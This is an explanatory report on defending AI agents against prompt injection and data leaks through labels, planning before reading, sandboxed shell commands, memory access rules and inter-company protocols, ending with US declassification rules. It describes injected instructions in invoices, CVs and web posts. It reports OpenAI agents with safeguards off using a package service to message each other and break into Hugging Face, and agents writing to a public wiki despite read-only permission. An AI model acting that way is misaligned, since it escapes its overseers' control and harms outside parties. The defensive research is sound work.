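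Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a text before the planning model reads it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user might have to approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort, but the user then has to notice if one of the items is an attack.

No attack succeeds in the AgentDojo comparison, partly because the researchers assumed that a person would reject any harmful action the monitor referred to them. A second benchmark, WASP, tests the software more directly because Prudentia needed no approvals there. The tasks were to comment on or upvote a post on a website that contained attacks. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, which the attackers' instructions often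 confused. These tasks suit the method unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

### Planning before reading, and remembering labels

Hiding text during one task does not help if the agent reads it from memory the next day. Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, for agents that keep information between requests. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details. An attacker has put a false bank account and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

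SPA handles each request in this order:

1. The planning model writes a complete plan from the user's request, a list of tools and short descriptions of saved results. It does not see the results themselves.
2. The software works out the labels that every step of the plan would produce, including steps inside an "if" or a loop.
3. If any step would break a rule, the software rejects the whole plan. It doesn't ask the model to try again, so the model cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.
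4. Otherwise, the software runs the plan exactly as written and saves the results with their labels.

On Tuesday, the planning model sees a description of the saved invoice and writes a plan to pay it, but never reads the hidden instruction. The bank account still has its untrusted label from Monday, and the payment tool accepts only trusted input, so SPA blocks the payment.

That protects the user from the attacker, but SPA would also refuse to pay an honest invoice, because invoices come from outside the company. With label checks on, the software rejected about 53% of the plans in the AgentDojo tests, mostly because they used a tool's untrusted output in an action that required trusted input.

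| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks split over several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo tasks split over several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

The label checks are meant for attacks that wait in memory and attacks that supply false values, such as the bank account. Girrens and Wang say that the benchmark only weakly tests the first kind, and they leave the second to future work. Most of the attacks in the benchmark tried to give the agent new instructions, which planning before reading prevents. Planning first had therefore already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the label checks seem to add too little benefit here to justify their drawbacks. The remaining 0.2% includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks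 although SPA had rejected the plan.

The agent still used its memory when label checks were on. If an earlier request had saved a result that a later request needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4% with them off. The tests used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so a stronger model might write more plans that pass the checks.

Girrens and Wang suggest ways to recover the lost usefulness, such as labelling individual fields and adding explicit checks that mark a value as trusted. For example, Aster could compare an invoice's account number with its list of approved suppliers. The agent could then pay known suppliers and refer any new account number to a person.

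### Labels for shell commands

Many agents can also run shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system. These are hard to check in advance because a short command can download and run a program that can read any file it has access to. Kim and colleagues designed Flowsh to watch what a command does instead of predicting it.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and starts with the label of the agent's context. Whenever the command opens a file or connects to a website, Flowsh adds that source's label. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them, discards them or asks a person. It checks network requests before they leave because nobody can take back information a server has received.

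Flowsh stores each label with its file, so the label remains in later sessions. This would suit memory stores that agents see as folders of text files. If Aster's finance agent saved its summary in such a folder, any command that later read it would take on the summary's restrictions. Flowsh also labels file names separately from their contents. This is useful because a file name like "Birch takeover" reveals the secret even to someone who never opens the file.

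Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on the same office and command-line tasks. They also ran 19 attack cases in which the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read the hostile text.

| Setting | Measure | No restrictions | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a person to approve actions | Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| | Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| | Command-line tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
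| | Approvals per completed command-line task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| With nobody to approve actions | Attacks that succeeded | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |
| | Office tasks completed | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| | Command-line tasks completed | 77.9% | 61.8% |

The unrestricted agent in the first setting could take any action, but someone had to approve each one that its software could not guarantee was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on command-line tasks. People may also answer more carefully when they receive fewer requests. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. But their own test used an idealised approver that never made a mistake, and they have not tested whether Flowsh's requests help real people decide.

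With nobody to approve actions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data and all 6 runs that used untrusted but public data. It completed only 6 of 27 runs (22.2%) when the task involved both untrusted and confidential data. Aster's summary of the memo, the calendar and the web page belongs in this last group, as does much other office work, because employees often compare private documents with material from outsiders.

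Flowsh's policy could still allow leaks in the tests where no attack succeeded. It allowed a network request if the recipient was allowed to read the data or if everything the agent had read was trusted. Kolluri and colleagues used the same either-or rule for tools that send data. This rule would let Aster's finance agent email the $40 price to a supplier as long as the agent had read only trusted documents. The rule stops an attacker from causing a leak, but it does not stop the well-meaning oversharing that Gupta and colleagues measured. Aster could instead require permission from the recipient's label in every case. Kim and colleagues say Flowsh supports this, but they expect it to lead to more approvals and fewer completed tasks.

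### Estimating which inputs mattered

A more precise label would reflect only what influenced an output. If the finance agent has read the Birch memo but the memo did not influence its order for printer paper, the order should not need the memo's label. In June 2026, Štorek and colleagues published a method for estimating this influence, called Geometric Information Flow (GIF).

GIF takes a passage in the model's context and makes small changes to the numbers in its embedding. It then measures how much the probabilities of the model's next word shift. If they hardly move, little information is flowing from the passage to the output. The score is:

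```
GIF = ½ × Σ log(1 + τ × λᵢ)
```

Here τ is the size of the changes, and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. In a hiring example, a job applicant hides an instruction in their CV. It tells the agent to recommend a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

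Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the score does not understate the flow when changes to the secret are small enough. This is weaker than noninterference, which covers any change. Replacing a takeover price of $40 with $45 is not a tiny change to an embedding, so a low score would not prove that the price had no effect.

The researchers used GIF to rank the words in recorded agent runs by their influence on what the agent did. They then checked whether hostile or private words ranked higher in runs that broke the rules than in runs that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six models, GIF scored 0.75 to 0.91 on AgentDojo and 0.84 to 0.92 on another prompt-injection benchmark, depending on how many of the top words they counted. It scored only 0.64 to 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks, so it detects attackers taking control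 better than it detects leaks of private information.

These tests used finished runs, so they measure detection, not how many tasks an agent could complete with GIF controlling it. On the prompt-injection benchmarks, another model judged whether an action broke the rules. Showing it only the single most influential passage instead of the whole run cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to between 27% and 37% of the original. Its verdicts were about as accurate, and sometimes more so. A company also doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's own model, because a model 200 times smaller gave nearly the same results.

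However, influence alone does not determine whether an action is acceptable. A delivery date on a supplier's page should influence an email about delivery. In the checks that need less computation, a language model decides whether an action is acceptable, so the company gives up the guarantee that led it to use labels. For now, GIF seems more useful for deciding which actions a person should look at than for removing labels automatically.

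### Who chooses the label?

All these systems start with labels somebody chose, and the combining rule preserves wrong labels as reliably as correct ones. Before 20 March, for example, a perfect monitor would have marked every summary of Aster's legal memo "internal" because the memo itself had that label.

Integrity labels can be wrong in the same way. In command-line tests of Flowsh, Kim and colleagues labelled websites as untrusted but made an exception for package repositories, which developers use to install software. The exception lets agents do ordinary programming work, but a hostile package from one of these repositories would enter the system as trusted.

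Coarse labels cause problems even when they are correct. Flowsh gives one label to everything from a website, so a company's own project on GitHub has the same integrity as a stranger's comment there. It also gives one label to each file, so the finance agent's whole summary would stay as restricted as the information about layoffs, even after the announcement.

### Norms that depend on purpose

A reader set lists who may see information but not what they may use it for. Eli's manager may need to know about his treatment to arrange cover, but should not use it to decide on a promotion. The reader, the fact and the label are the same for both uses. Contextual integrity can distinguish them by the terms on which Eli shared the information, which a reader set does not record.

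Permissions to act have a similar problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box. A fixed label on the issue cannot express this difference because the permissions needed depend on the request.

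A company could build purposes into its labels by creating narrower groups, such as "finance staff working on Birch". This works when there are few purposes and the software can tell which one applies, for example from the credentials an agent uses. Otherwise the purpose has to be inferred from what the user typed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that words like "sensitive" depend on context and that current systems usually have a language model translate them into rules without checking the result. The monitor may then enforce a wrong rule, even if it works perfectly.

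CaMeL's policies can express requirements that a simple lattice cannot, such as that a payment address come from a particular source. However, Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL is secure only if someone has written the policy for every tool correctly, whereas a lattice applies one rule everywhere.

### Recipients outside the system

Labels work only where software enforces them. When Aster's procurement agent emails a supplier, the monitor can check whether the supplier may read the message, but it can't control what the supplier's agent then does with the message. Aster can send the label too, but the label has an effect only if the supplier chooses to run software that can interpret and enforce it.

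It can also be hard to tell where the system ends. In 2026, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes during internal training and tests, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents could not connect directly to the internet, but they could all use a service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI had not restricted what that service could do for them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents used it to communicate with each other and to send requests to outside servers, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

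Flowsh treats every network request as a disclosure, even a request to read a web page. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki and exchanged messages there. A monitor that counted only emails and uploads as disclosures would have missed those messages.

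## Sharing memory and messages across users, deployments and companies

When an agent reads from a shared memory store, software can check access at three points. It can exclude forbidden entries from the search. It can search everything and drop the forbidden entries before the model reads the results. Or it can let the model read everything and check only what the model writes.

The last option is the weakest, because a model that has read a secret can paraphrase it or act on it in a way that reveals it. The first two both keep the secret from the model, but restricting the search beforehand leaves the agent with more to use than filtering the results afterward. If the software drops nine of the ten closest matches after a search, the agent has one entry to work with, whereas a search restricted from the start can return ten entries it can use.

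*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that many people share, comes closest to a measured comparison. Its 91 long simulated episodes each involve about 13 people, such as the staff, patients and relatives at a clinic. The assistant receives each asker's identity and the access rules. Each cell in the table gives the share of legitimate questions that GPT-5.4 answered properly, then the share of restricted questions on which it broke the rules.

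| What the model reads | Medical | Office | Education | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 91.4% / 10.4% | 89.6% / 33.9% | 85.6% / 12.8% | 73.4% / 16.8% |
| Search results | 64.8% / 25.0% | 74.0% / 29.8% | 32.8% / 12.8% | 51.1% / 19.0% |
| Search results, using access rules | 37.1% / 10.9% | 76.0% / 19.9% | 22.2% / 9.4% | 39.1% / 14.7% |

Adding access rules to the search reduced violations in all four settings, but violations remained common, and in three of the settings the assistant answered far fewer legitimate questions. People in these episodes change permissions in ordinary conversation, so a system has to work out the current rules from the text before it can apply them.

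The top row makes late checking look better than it is. The benchmark scores only the assistant's reply, so a model that reads every secret but reveals none gets full marks. Secrets are also hard to withhold. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system classed its reply as redacted, but the reply revealed which chart it was.

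### Authorization before context

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, describes a stricter early check for a personal agent that talks to its owner and to other people. It works as follows:

1. When the agent records a fact from a conversation, the software tags the fact with its audience, meaning everyone who was in that conversation.
2. On each later turn, the software reads from the messaging channel who is present now. If that evidence is missing or inconsistent, it assumes that anyone could be reading.
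3. It admits a fact only if everyone present belongs to the fact's audience.
4. It builds the model's context from the admitted facts and keeps an exact copy, with the source and audience of each.

With V for the people present and A for a fact's audience, the third step is:

```
V ⊆ A
```

This applies the reader-set rule from information-flow control when memory enters the context. But here nobody has to choose the label, because it comes from who was present.

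Suppose Aster's finance director discusses the Birch price with a lawyer while her agent takes notes. The agent can use the price whenever it is talking to the director, the lawyer or both. If a supplier joins the chat, the price is removed from the agent's context. The agent can always use at least as much information with a smaller group as with a larger group that contains it, since if V₁ ⊆ V₂ and V₂ ⊆ A, then V₁ ⊆ A.

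The rule also limits how far poisoned memory can spread. If an attacker plants text in a chat with the director, its audience is only the two of them, and nothing in the text can add anyone else. But the director's agent can still read the text and obey it, so the rule protects confidentiality, but integrity needs other defences.

Liu tested an implementation on 79 synthetic scenarios. No forbidden fact entered the context, every allowed fact did, and the software fell back to public information in all 16 cases that called for it. A baseline with no access check admitted forbidden facts in all 79 scenarios, as designed. Liu argues against checking the output but didn't test an output check for comparison. Liu acknowledges that the rule itself guarantees that no forbidden fact enters the context, so the test shows that the code applies the rule correctly. It doesn't measure how the system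 would perform if, for example, an attacker forged the list of participants.

The same decision applies to three kinds of store. For long-term summaries, the software puts the permitted audiences into the search query. For a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people and things, it fetches entries and then drops the forbidden ones. The graph also holds summaries of everything known about a person, which can combine facts from several conversations without recording the sources. The software can't check these summaries fact by fact, so it withholds them from everyone except the owner.

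This rule would have stopped the first leak at Aster. If only finance staff were present when the finance agent saved its summary, the support agent could not have retrieved it while talking to a customer. After the announcement, the summary would stay restricted, but the support agent could quote the press release, which has a public audience of its own.

The rule works less well for a team whose members change. A banker who joins the deal on 9 March was not in any earlier conversation, so the agent can't use those conversations when the banker is present, even if the banker is clearly entitled to them. Liu accepts this overblocking because widening an audience safely would require the software to infer who already knows what.

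### Permissions that change over time

Aster could instead check each memory against people's current permissions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a separate store. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed something in between.

Their system keeps private memories for each user alongside shared ones. It also keeps two lists that can change at any time: which agents each user may call on, and which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. Every memory has a permanent record of when it was made, for whom, by which agents and from which resources. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read a memory m if:

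```
agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t)   and   resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)
```

The user must currently have access to every agent that helped make the memory, and the agent must currently have access to every resource that went into it. The banker could read the deal team's shared notes as soon as Aster gave them access to the agents that helped write the notes. The support agent could not read them, because it has no access to the deal folder. If Aster revoked an agent's access to the folder, that agent would also lose access to the shared notes made from it, though not to what it had already read or sent.

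The check is coarse, like a single label on a whole file. After 16 March, Aster could use it to release the notes about the price without those about the layoffs only if it treated each document in the deal folder as a separate resource.

Rezazadeh and colleagues mostly measured efficiency. When half of five users' questions overlapped, sharing memory cut calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, accuracy rose as they granted permissions and fell as they revoked them. They also checked that users reached only the agents and databases they were allowed to use. None of these tests measured whether the text of a shared memory revealed something it shouldn't have. That matters because the researchers concede that the language model that redacts memories before the system saves them may sometimes breach the policy.

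### Letting a model choose who may read

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft, requires less of its users because a language model reads each new memory and labels it private or public. The index then enforces the label, so a search on behalf of one user never covers another user's private memories.

Access checks strictly enforce each memory's label, but a model chooses the label and can get it wrong. Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users. GPT-5.4 chose the right label most often, 96.0% of the time, and the weakest model did so 89.5% of the time. Even the best model therefore mislabeled about one memory in 25 before any access check. The score counts marking a secret public and hiding something harmless as equal mistakes, although the first is usually much worse.

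AIM's prompt tells the model to treat deadlines and organisational announcements as signs of public information. "Aster will announce the Birch deal on 16 March" fits both descriptions, so the model could easily label it public. Neither label is correct for this memory, because "private" would hide it from the rest of the deal team and "public" would show it to every user. The researchers suggest adding labels for particular groups in future. They also note that users can put false information into public memory, where every other user's agent may retrieve it.

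Another approach is to share finished work but not conversations. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), a shared workspace holds task settings, code and the latest version of a report, but no transcripts or logs. Owners control it, stewards may edit it, and viewers may only load it, add their own data or ask questions. This would keep out the casual notes that caused the trouble at Aster. However, viewers can also ask about the data behind a report, so that data needs its own access check.

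### How connections between agents affect leaks

Access also depends on which agents can talk to each other. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a group of four to six a document containing personal details. Another agent tried to extract them by presenting its questions as necessary for a shared task, while the rest cooperated normally. The test used 25 tasks with 104 personal details in total, and each conversation lasted up to ten rounds.

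With six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details when every agent could see every other agent's messages, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. The agent with the document was at one end of the chain, and the table shows the recovery rate by the number of steps between that agent and the attacker.

| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
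| Chain | 21.8% | 13.5% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Circle | 29.5% | 15.4% | 6.1% | – | – |

Each extra step roughly halved the leak. Neighbours in the chain leaked to each other at about the same rate as agents in the fully connected group (22–28% in both), so the fully connected group seems to do worse mainly because all its agents are neighbours. A shared memory store has a similar effect, which fits the rise in misdirected facts that Gupta and colleagues saw when they added one.

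Most leaks happened in the first three or four rounds, so cutting conversations short would help only if the limit were very low. Dates and places leaked most, while regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked at all.

The models tested are old, and the pattern is weaker in those that leaked less. GPT-4o leaked 4.5% in the fully connected group of six and 2.2% in the chain, and with five agents GPT-4o-mini leaked slightly more in the chain. Distance also makes useful facts harder to share, since they pass through the same agents, and the study did not measure this effect. Aster could reasonably put several steps between its finance and support agents, which seldom need each other, but not between finance and procurement.

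### What crosses between two companies' agents

Inside Aster, one company runs the store, the agents and the checks. This is no longer true when Aster's procurement agent sends next year's motor forecast to a supplier's sales agent, which may use it only to price one order.

The two agents might use A2A, the open standard for messages between agents. Version 1.0 froze in March 2026. It standardises four things, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August. An agent card describes an agent, including what it can do and how to authenticate to it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a history. A message contains text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces.

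Companies can sign their agent cards to help establish identity, and Red Hat (2025) says a calling agent should also check the other server's security certificate, as a web browser does. The receiving server decides whether to authorise each request. An agent can pause a task to ask for permission, and the request for permission passes along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide.

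But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. It also says that A2A provides neither a cryptographically verifiable identity for the agent itself nor permissions limited to one task. AGNTCY is an open-source project developing an identity system to fill this gap, so it has an interest in drawing attention to it. The gap still matters here because permission limited to a task is the closest a protocol could come to "for pricing this order only".

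The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is similar. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional for developers. Where they include it, the agent presents a token, a digital pass that names the server it is for, and the server must check that the token is meant for it. A token for the supplier's catalogue therefore won't give access to Aster's bank account. The server can also apply its own policy before it answers. These checks concern who may make a request, and the token doesn't affect what the recipient does with a document once the server has sent it.

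The July 2026 revision also removed sessions from the protocol, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. A server that needs to connect a request with an earlier one must issue a reference and have the agent send it back. If an earlier exchange was confidential, the server and the agent must keep track of that themselves.

Aster can still send labels to its supplier as data. A2A messages can carry extra metadata, and agents list the extensions they support, so the two could agree on an extension for labels. They could use the metadata field in MCP requests the same way. A2A rightly treats extension data as untrusted, since an attacker could mark a hostile instruction as trusted. The supplier should therefore determine integrity labels itself. It can more safely accept a confidentiality label from Aster, because a false one would only make it more careful than necessary.

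Aster can't see what happens to the label next, because A2A keeps each agent's workings private. The supplier's agent might read the label and then save the forecast in a memory store that has no place for labels, so the restriction would be lost.

### Firewalls between agents

Aster can enforce rules on its own side of the exchange without the supplier's help. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues designed three layers of protection for an assistant that plans a trip by negotiating with other companies' agents.

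One firewall converts incoming messages from free text into a fixed format for the task. For Aster, the format might have fields for price, quantity and delivery date. A hidden instruction or a sales pitch has no field to go in, so the assistant never reads it. A second firewall passes on only as much detail from the user's data as the task requires. A third layer checks and corrects the assistant's course of action as the conversation continues. The system derives the rules for each kind of task from earlier simulated conversations.

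The fixed format is the most dependable part, but it excludes honest messages that nobody planned for. A supplier could not warn Aster about a faulty batch of motors if the format had no field for it. Similarly, rules from simulations may miss a trick that never came up in the simulations. Once the second firewall lets the forecast through, neither the firewall nor the label controls it.

### Rules that travel with the data

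Computer scientists tried to control what recipients do with data long before companies had AI agents. A sticky policy is a set of usage rules attached to a piece of data and meant to stay with the data wherever it goes. Günter Karjoth, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner of IBM described the idea for customer records in 2002. The US government's originator control is a similar restriction for documents, which forbids recipients to pass a document on without its author's consent.

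To help enforce the attached rules, Marco Casassa Mont and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard proposed in 2003 that the sender encrypt the data and bind the rules to it. The recipient then has to ask a trusted third party for the key. The third party checks that the recipient meets the conditions, records the request and releases the key.

This controls who opens the data and leaves evidence that they did. However, once the supplier's agent has decrypted the forecast, it holds ordinary text that it can summarise, store or forward. The sender can attach a rule to the forecast, but after decryption only the supplier's system can enforce that rule or apply it to anything the agent writes from the forecast.

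### Contract, audit, hardware or silence

A contract can state a purpose that is hard to express in software. Aster's supplier could promise to use the forecast only for pricing and to delete it afterwards. The promise binds the supplier's staff as well as its agents, and a supplier that wants more orders has a reason to keep it. But Aster can seek penalties only after a breach, and only if it discovers the breach. A contract is a poor way to protect the takeover price, because no payment from a small supplier would undo a leak to the stock market.

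Audits make breaches easier to find. Aster could require the supplier to keep logs of what its agents read and sent, preferably ones the agents can't edit. It could also give each supplier a slightly different forecast, so that it could trace a leaked figure to its source even after a model had paraphrased the text around it. Neither method prevents a leak, and an auditor who sees only the logs a supplier chooses to keep may miss one.

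Trusted hardware comes closest to enforcing Aster's rules on the supplier's computers. Some processors can isolate a program from the machine's owner and sign a statement of which program is running. Aster could release the key to its forecast only after checking that the program enforces its labels, so it would not have to rely on the supplier's promise. But the program would have to contain the supplier's agent, its memory and its tools, because anything outside could ignore the labels. Someone at the supplier must also eventually see a result, which the hardware can't protect after that. The supplier might also be able to break the hardware's protection, since it has physical access to its own servers. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers with such access extracted the keys that processors use to sign these statements.

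Withholding data is the only protection that doesn't depend on the recipient. Aster can easily withhold the takeover price, because no supplier needs it to sell motors. The forecast is harder to withhold, because a supplier that knows nothing about next year's demand can't reserve capacity or offer a volume discount. Aster could sensibly send the forecast under contract to a supplier it has dealt with for years, and tell a new supplier only the size of the first order.

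## How governments downgrade and declassify information

Governments have changed the labels on secret documents for decades, and have had to decide who may change a label, when, and who needs to be told about the change. The main US rules are the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Barack Obama, and the regulation that implements it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), also known as 32 CFR Part 2001. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system. The order still governed classification in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and the regulation was also in force that month.

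The order uses "downgrading" only for moving information to a lower level of secrecy, such as from Top Secret to Secret. Declassifying information ends its status as a national secret.

### Who may classify information

Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other designated officials may classify new information. They can delegate this power, but only in writing. Whoever classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The information must also be under the government's control and fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations. Officials label it "Confidential" if disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "Top Secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage.

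Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, and if they are unsure of the level, they must choose the lower one.

An employee who produces information that seems secret but has no power to classify it must protect it and send it to an agency that has that power. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Aster's finance agent could have treated its summary of the Birch deal this way, keeping it in private memory until someone in finance chose a label.

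To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that they require the information for an authorised government task. Unlike a plain list of permitted readers, the need-to-know requirement depends on the reader's purpose, but someone has to judge whether the reader meets it.

### Markings that pass to new documents

Officials mark each portion of a document, usually a paragraph, as (TS), (S), (C) or (U), where U means unclassified. The whole document takes the level of its most secret portion. If Aster borrowed this system and treated the layoffs as more sensitive than the deal, the finance agent's summary might look like this:

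```
SECRET

(C) Aster will buy Birch at $40 a share.
(C) Aster will announce the deal on 16 March.
(S) Layoffs will follow.
(U) Birch is publicly traded.

Classified By:  Finance agent, for the finance director
Derived From:   Multiple Sources (list attached)
Declassify On:  30 April
```

Derivative classification means putting existing classified information into a new document in a new form, such as a summary, and marking the document to match its sources. The writer doesn't need the authority to classify new information, but must be identifiable, list the sources and be trained every two years.

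If the sources have different release dates, the new document takes the latest. The whole summary above therefore has a release date of 30 April, when Aster is expected to tell the affected employees about the layoffs, even though the price becomes public on 16 March. A reader could work out from the attached list of sources that the price can be shared earlier, but one who looked only at the date would keep it secret for six weeks too long.

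Nearly all classification is derivative. Lauren Harper reports in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that agencies counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017. With more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, a single mistaken label can spread widely. ISOO has not published totals for later years because the agencies' data were so poor.

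The implementing rule forbids deriving a classified document from a wiki or blog whose contents lack proper markings. If a database can't determine the right marking for a search result, the result must carry the highest classification level in the database and a warning not to use it as a source. A shared memory store that agents keep rewriting is much like an unmarked wiki. Under this rule, an agent at Aster that found a note about Birch in such a store would have to return to the original document before writing anything based on the note.

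### Dates and automatic declassification

The official who first classifies information also decides when it will be declassified. The official chooses a date or event within ten years by which the information should no longer be sensitive. If there isn't one, the usual period is ten years, and the maximum is normally 25. An event must be reasonably definite and foreseeable, such as the completion of a military operation. Aster's announcement would qualify, but "when the price is no longer sensitive" would not. The information is declassified on the chosen date or event unless an official has already extended the period.

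Records of permanent historical value are also automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. An agency can seek exemptions for specific information in nine categories, including intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, codes and active war plans. It must normally apply at least a year in advance, and a panel from several agencies can refuse. The limit for most exempt records is 50 years, but those that would identify a human source or reveal key designs for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

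This means secrecy usually lapses if nobody acts. But if a memory store has labels without dates, an agent keeps withholding the takeover price until someone changes the label.

### Changing a label early and telling holders

Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification, even if its declassification date has not arrived. The official who classified it can do this, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority to declassify. They cross out the old marking and record who made the change and when.

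Officials may not have to announce a downgrade that holders already expect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Downgrading* (1983), a rule written for an earlier executive order, officials must promptly notify known holders of a downgrade unless it was scheduled from the start. Similarly, under the current rule, officials who extend how long information stays classified must make reasonable attempts to notify all known holders.

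Notice matters more for an upgrade than for a downgrade, because someone who misses an upgrade may disclose the information, while someone who misses a downgrade only protects it for longer than necessary. When the government upgrades material that contractors hold, a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to change the markings, move the material to suitably secure storage, including on their computer networks, and notify everyone to whom they sent it.

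Some military rules have gone further. A Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1999) let officials classify information they had already circulated as unclassified only if they still controlled it. A Navy manual, *Declassification Downgrading And Upgrading*, lets officials raise a classification only if they can promptly notify all known holders of the material and can retrieve it from any who lack clearance for the higher level.

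Under the Navy's standard, Aster's lawyers could not restrict the legal memo on 20 March until they could reach everyone known to have it. That rule would stop them from promising protection they couldn't deliver, but it would also leave the memo open to the whole company while they searched. Aster would do better to restrict the memo immediately and then track down the copies.

### Compilation, leaks and originator control

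Unclassified facts can become secret when someone combines them. Suppose a navy openly orders fuel, food and ammunition from three suppliers. A list of all three deliveries might reveal when a ship will sail. The White House order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't and disclosing that connection could damage national security. A document can then be Secret as a whole even though every paragraph is marked (U), and instructions must explain when the pieces count as secret together. Software that only applies the strictest label among the sources would label the list unclassified, so someone has to notice the connection.

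A leak does not automatically declassify information, so officials may have to protect information that anyone can read in a newspaper. This rule is useful because an official who confirms a leaked report makes it more credible. Similarly, Aster's support agent would do harm on 10 March by confirming a supplier's guess about the Birch price. The rule makes less sense once nobody doubts the report, but officials can then choose to declassify the information.

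Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, if their existence is secret. This protects a secret only if the agency sometimes gives the same answer when there are no records. If Aster's support agent declined to comment on true rumours but denied false ones, a customer could soon learn that "no comment" meant a rumour was true.

Originator control lets the source of a document limit where it goes next. Under the 2009 order, an agency that receives classified information may normally pass it to another US agency without the source's consent, provided the new readers qualify for access. The source can mark a document to require consent, and documents older than the order require it by default.

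This approval requirement lets an agency limit who learns about a vulnerable informant, but other agencies may have to wait for an answer before they can warn someone. If there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may share the information without approval and must promptly tell the agency that supplied it. Aster could mark its motor forecast "ask before forwarding", but it would also need to give the supplier's agent someone to ask and answer quickly, or the supplier might ignore the restriction.

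### The withdrawn records at the National Archives

The rules make it hard to reclassify information after an authorised release. The agency head must determine in writing, for each document, that reclassifying it will prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. The government must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, so it must know who most of the holders are and be able to reach them. If the information has been online, officials must consider how often people have viewed and copied it.

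These conditions don't apply if someone declassified the information without proper authority. Legally, the information stayed classified, so officials only have to restore its markings. Agencies relied heavily on this distinction when they began removing documents from the open shelves of the National Archives in 1999, because they believed other reviewers had released their secrets without permission. Some of the removals took place under secret agreements between the Archives and the agencies.

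In December 2005, the researcher Matthew Aid raised concerns about the withdrawal of historical records, and he then supplied 15 examples. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that ten efforts had removed at least 25,315 records. The auditors sampled records from five groups of withdrawals and judged whether the contents still met the standard for secrecy and whether the agency had followed the rules.

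| Withdrawals | Records | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
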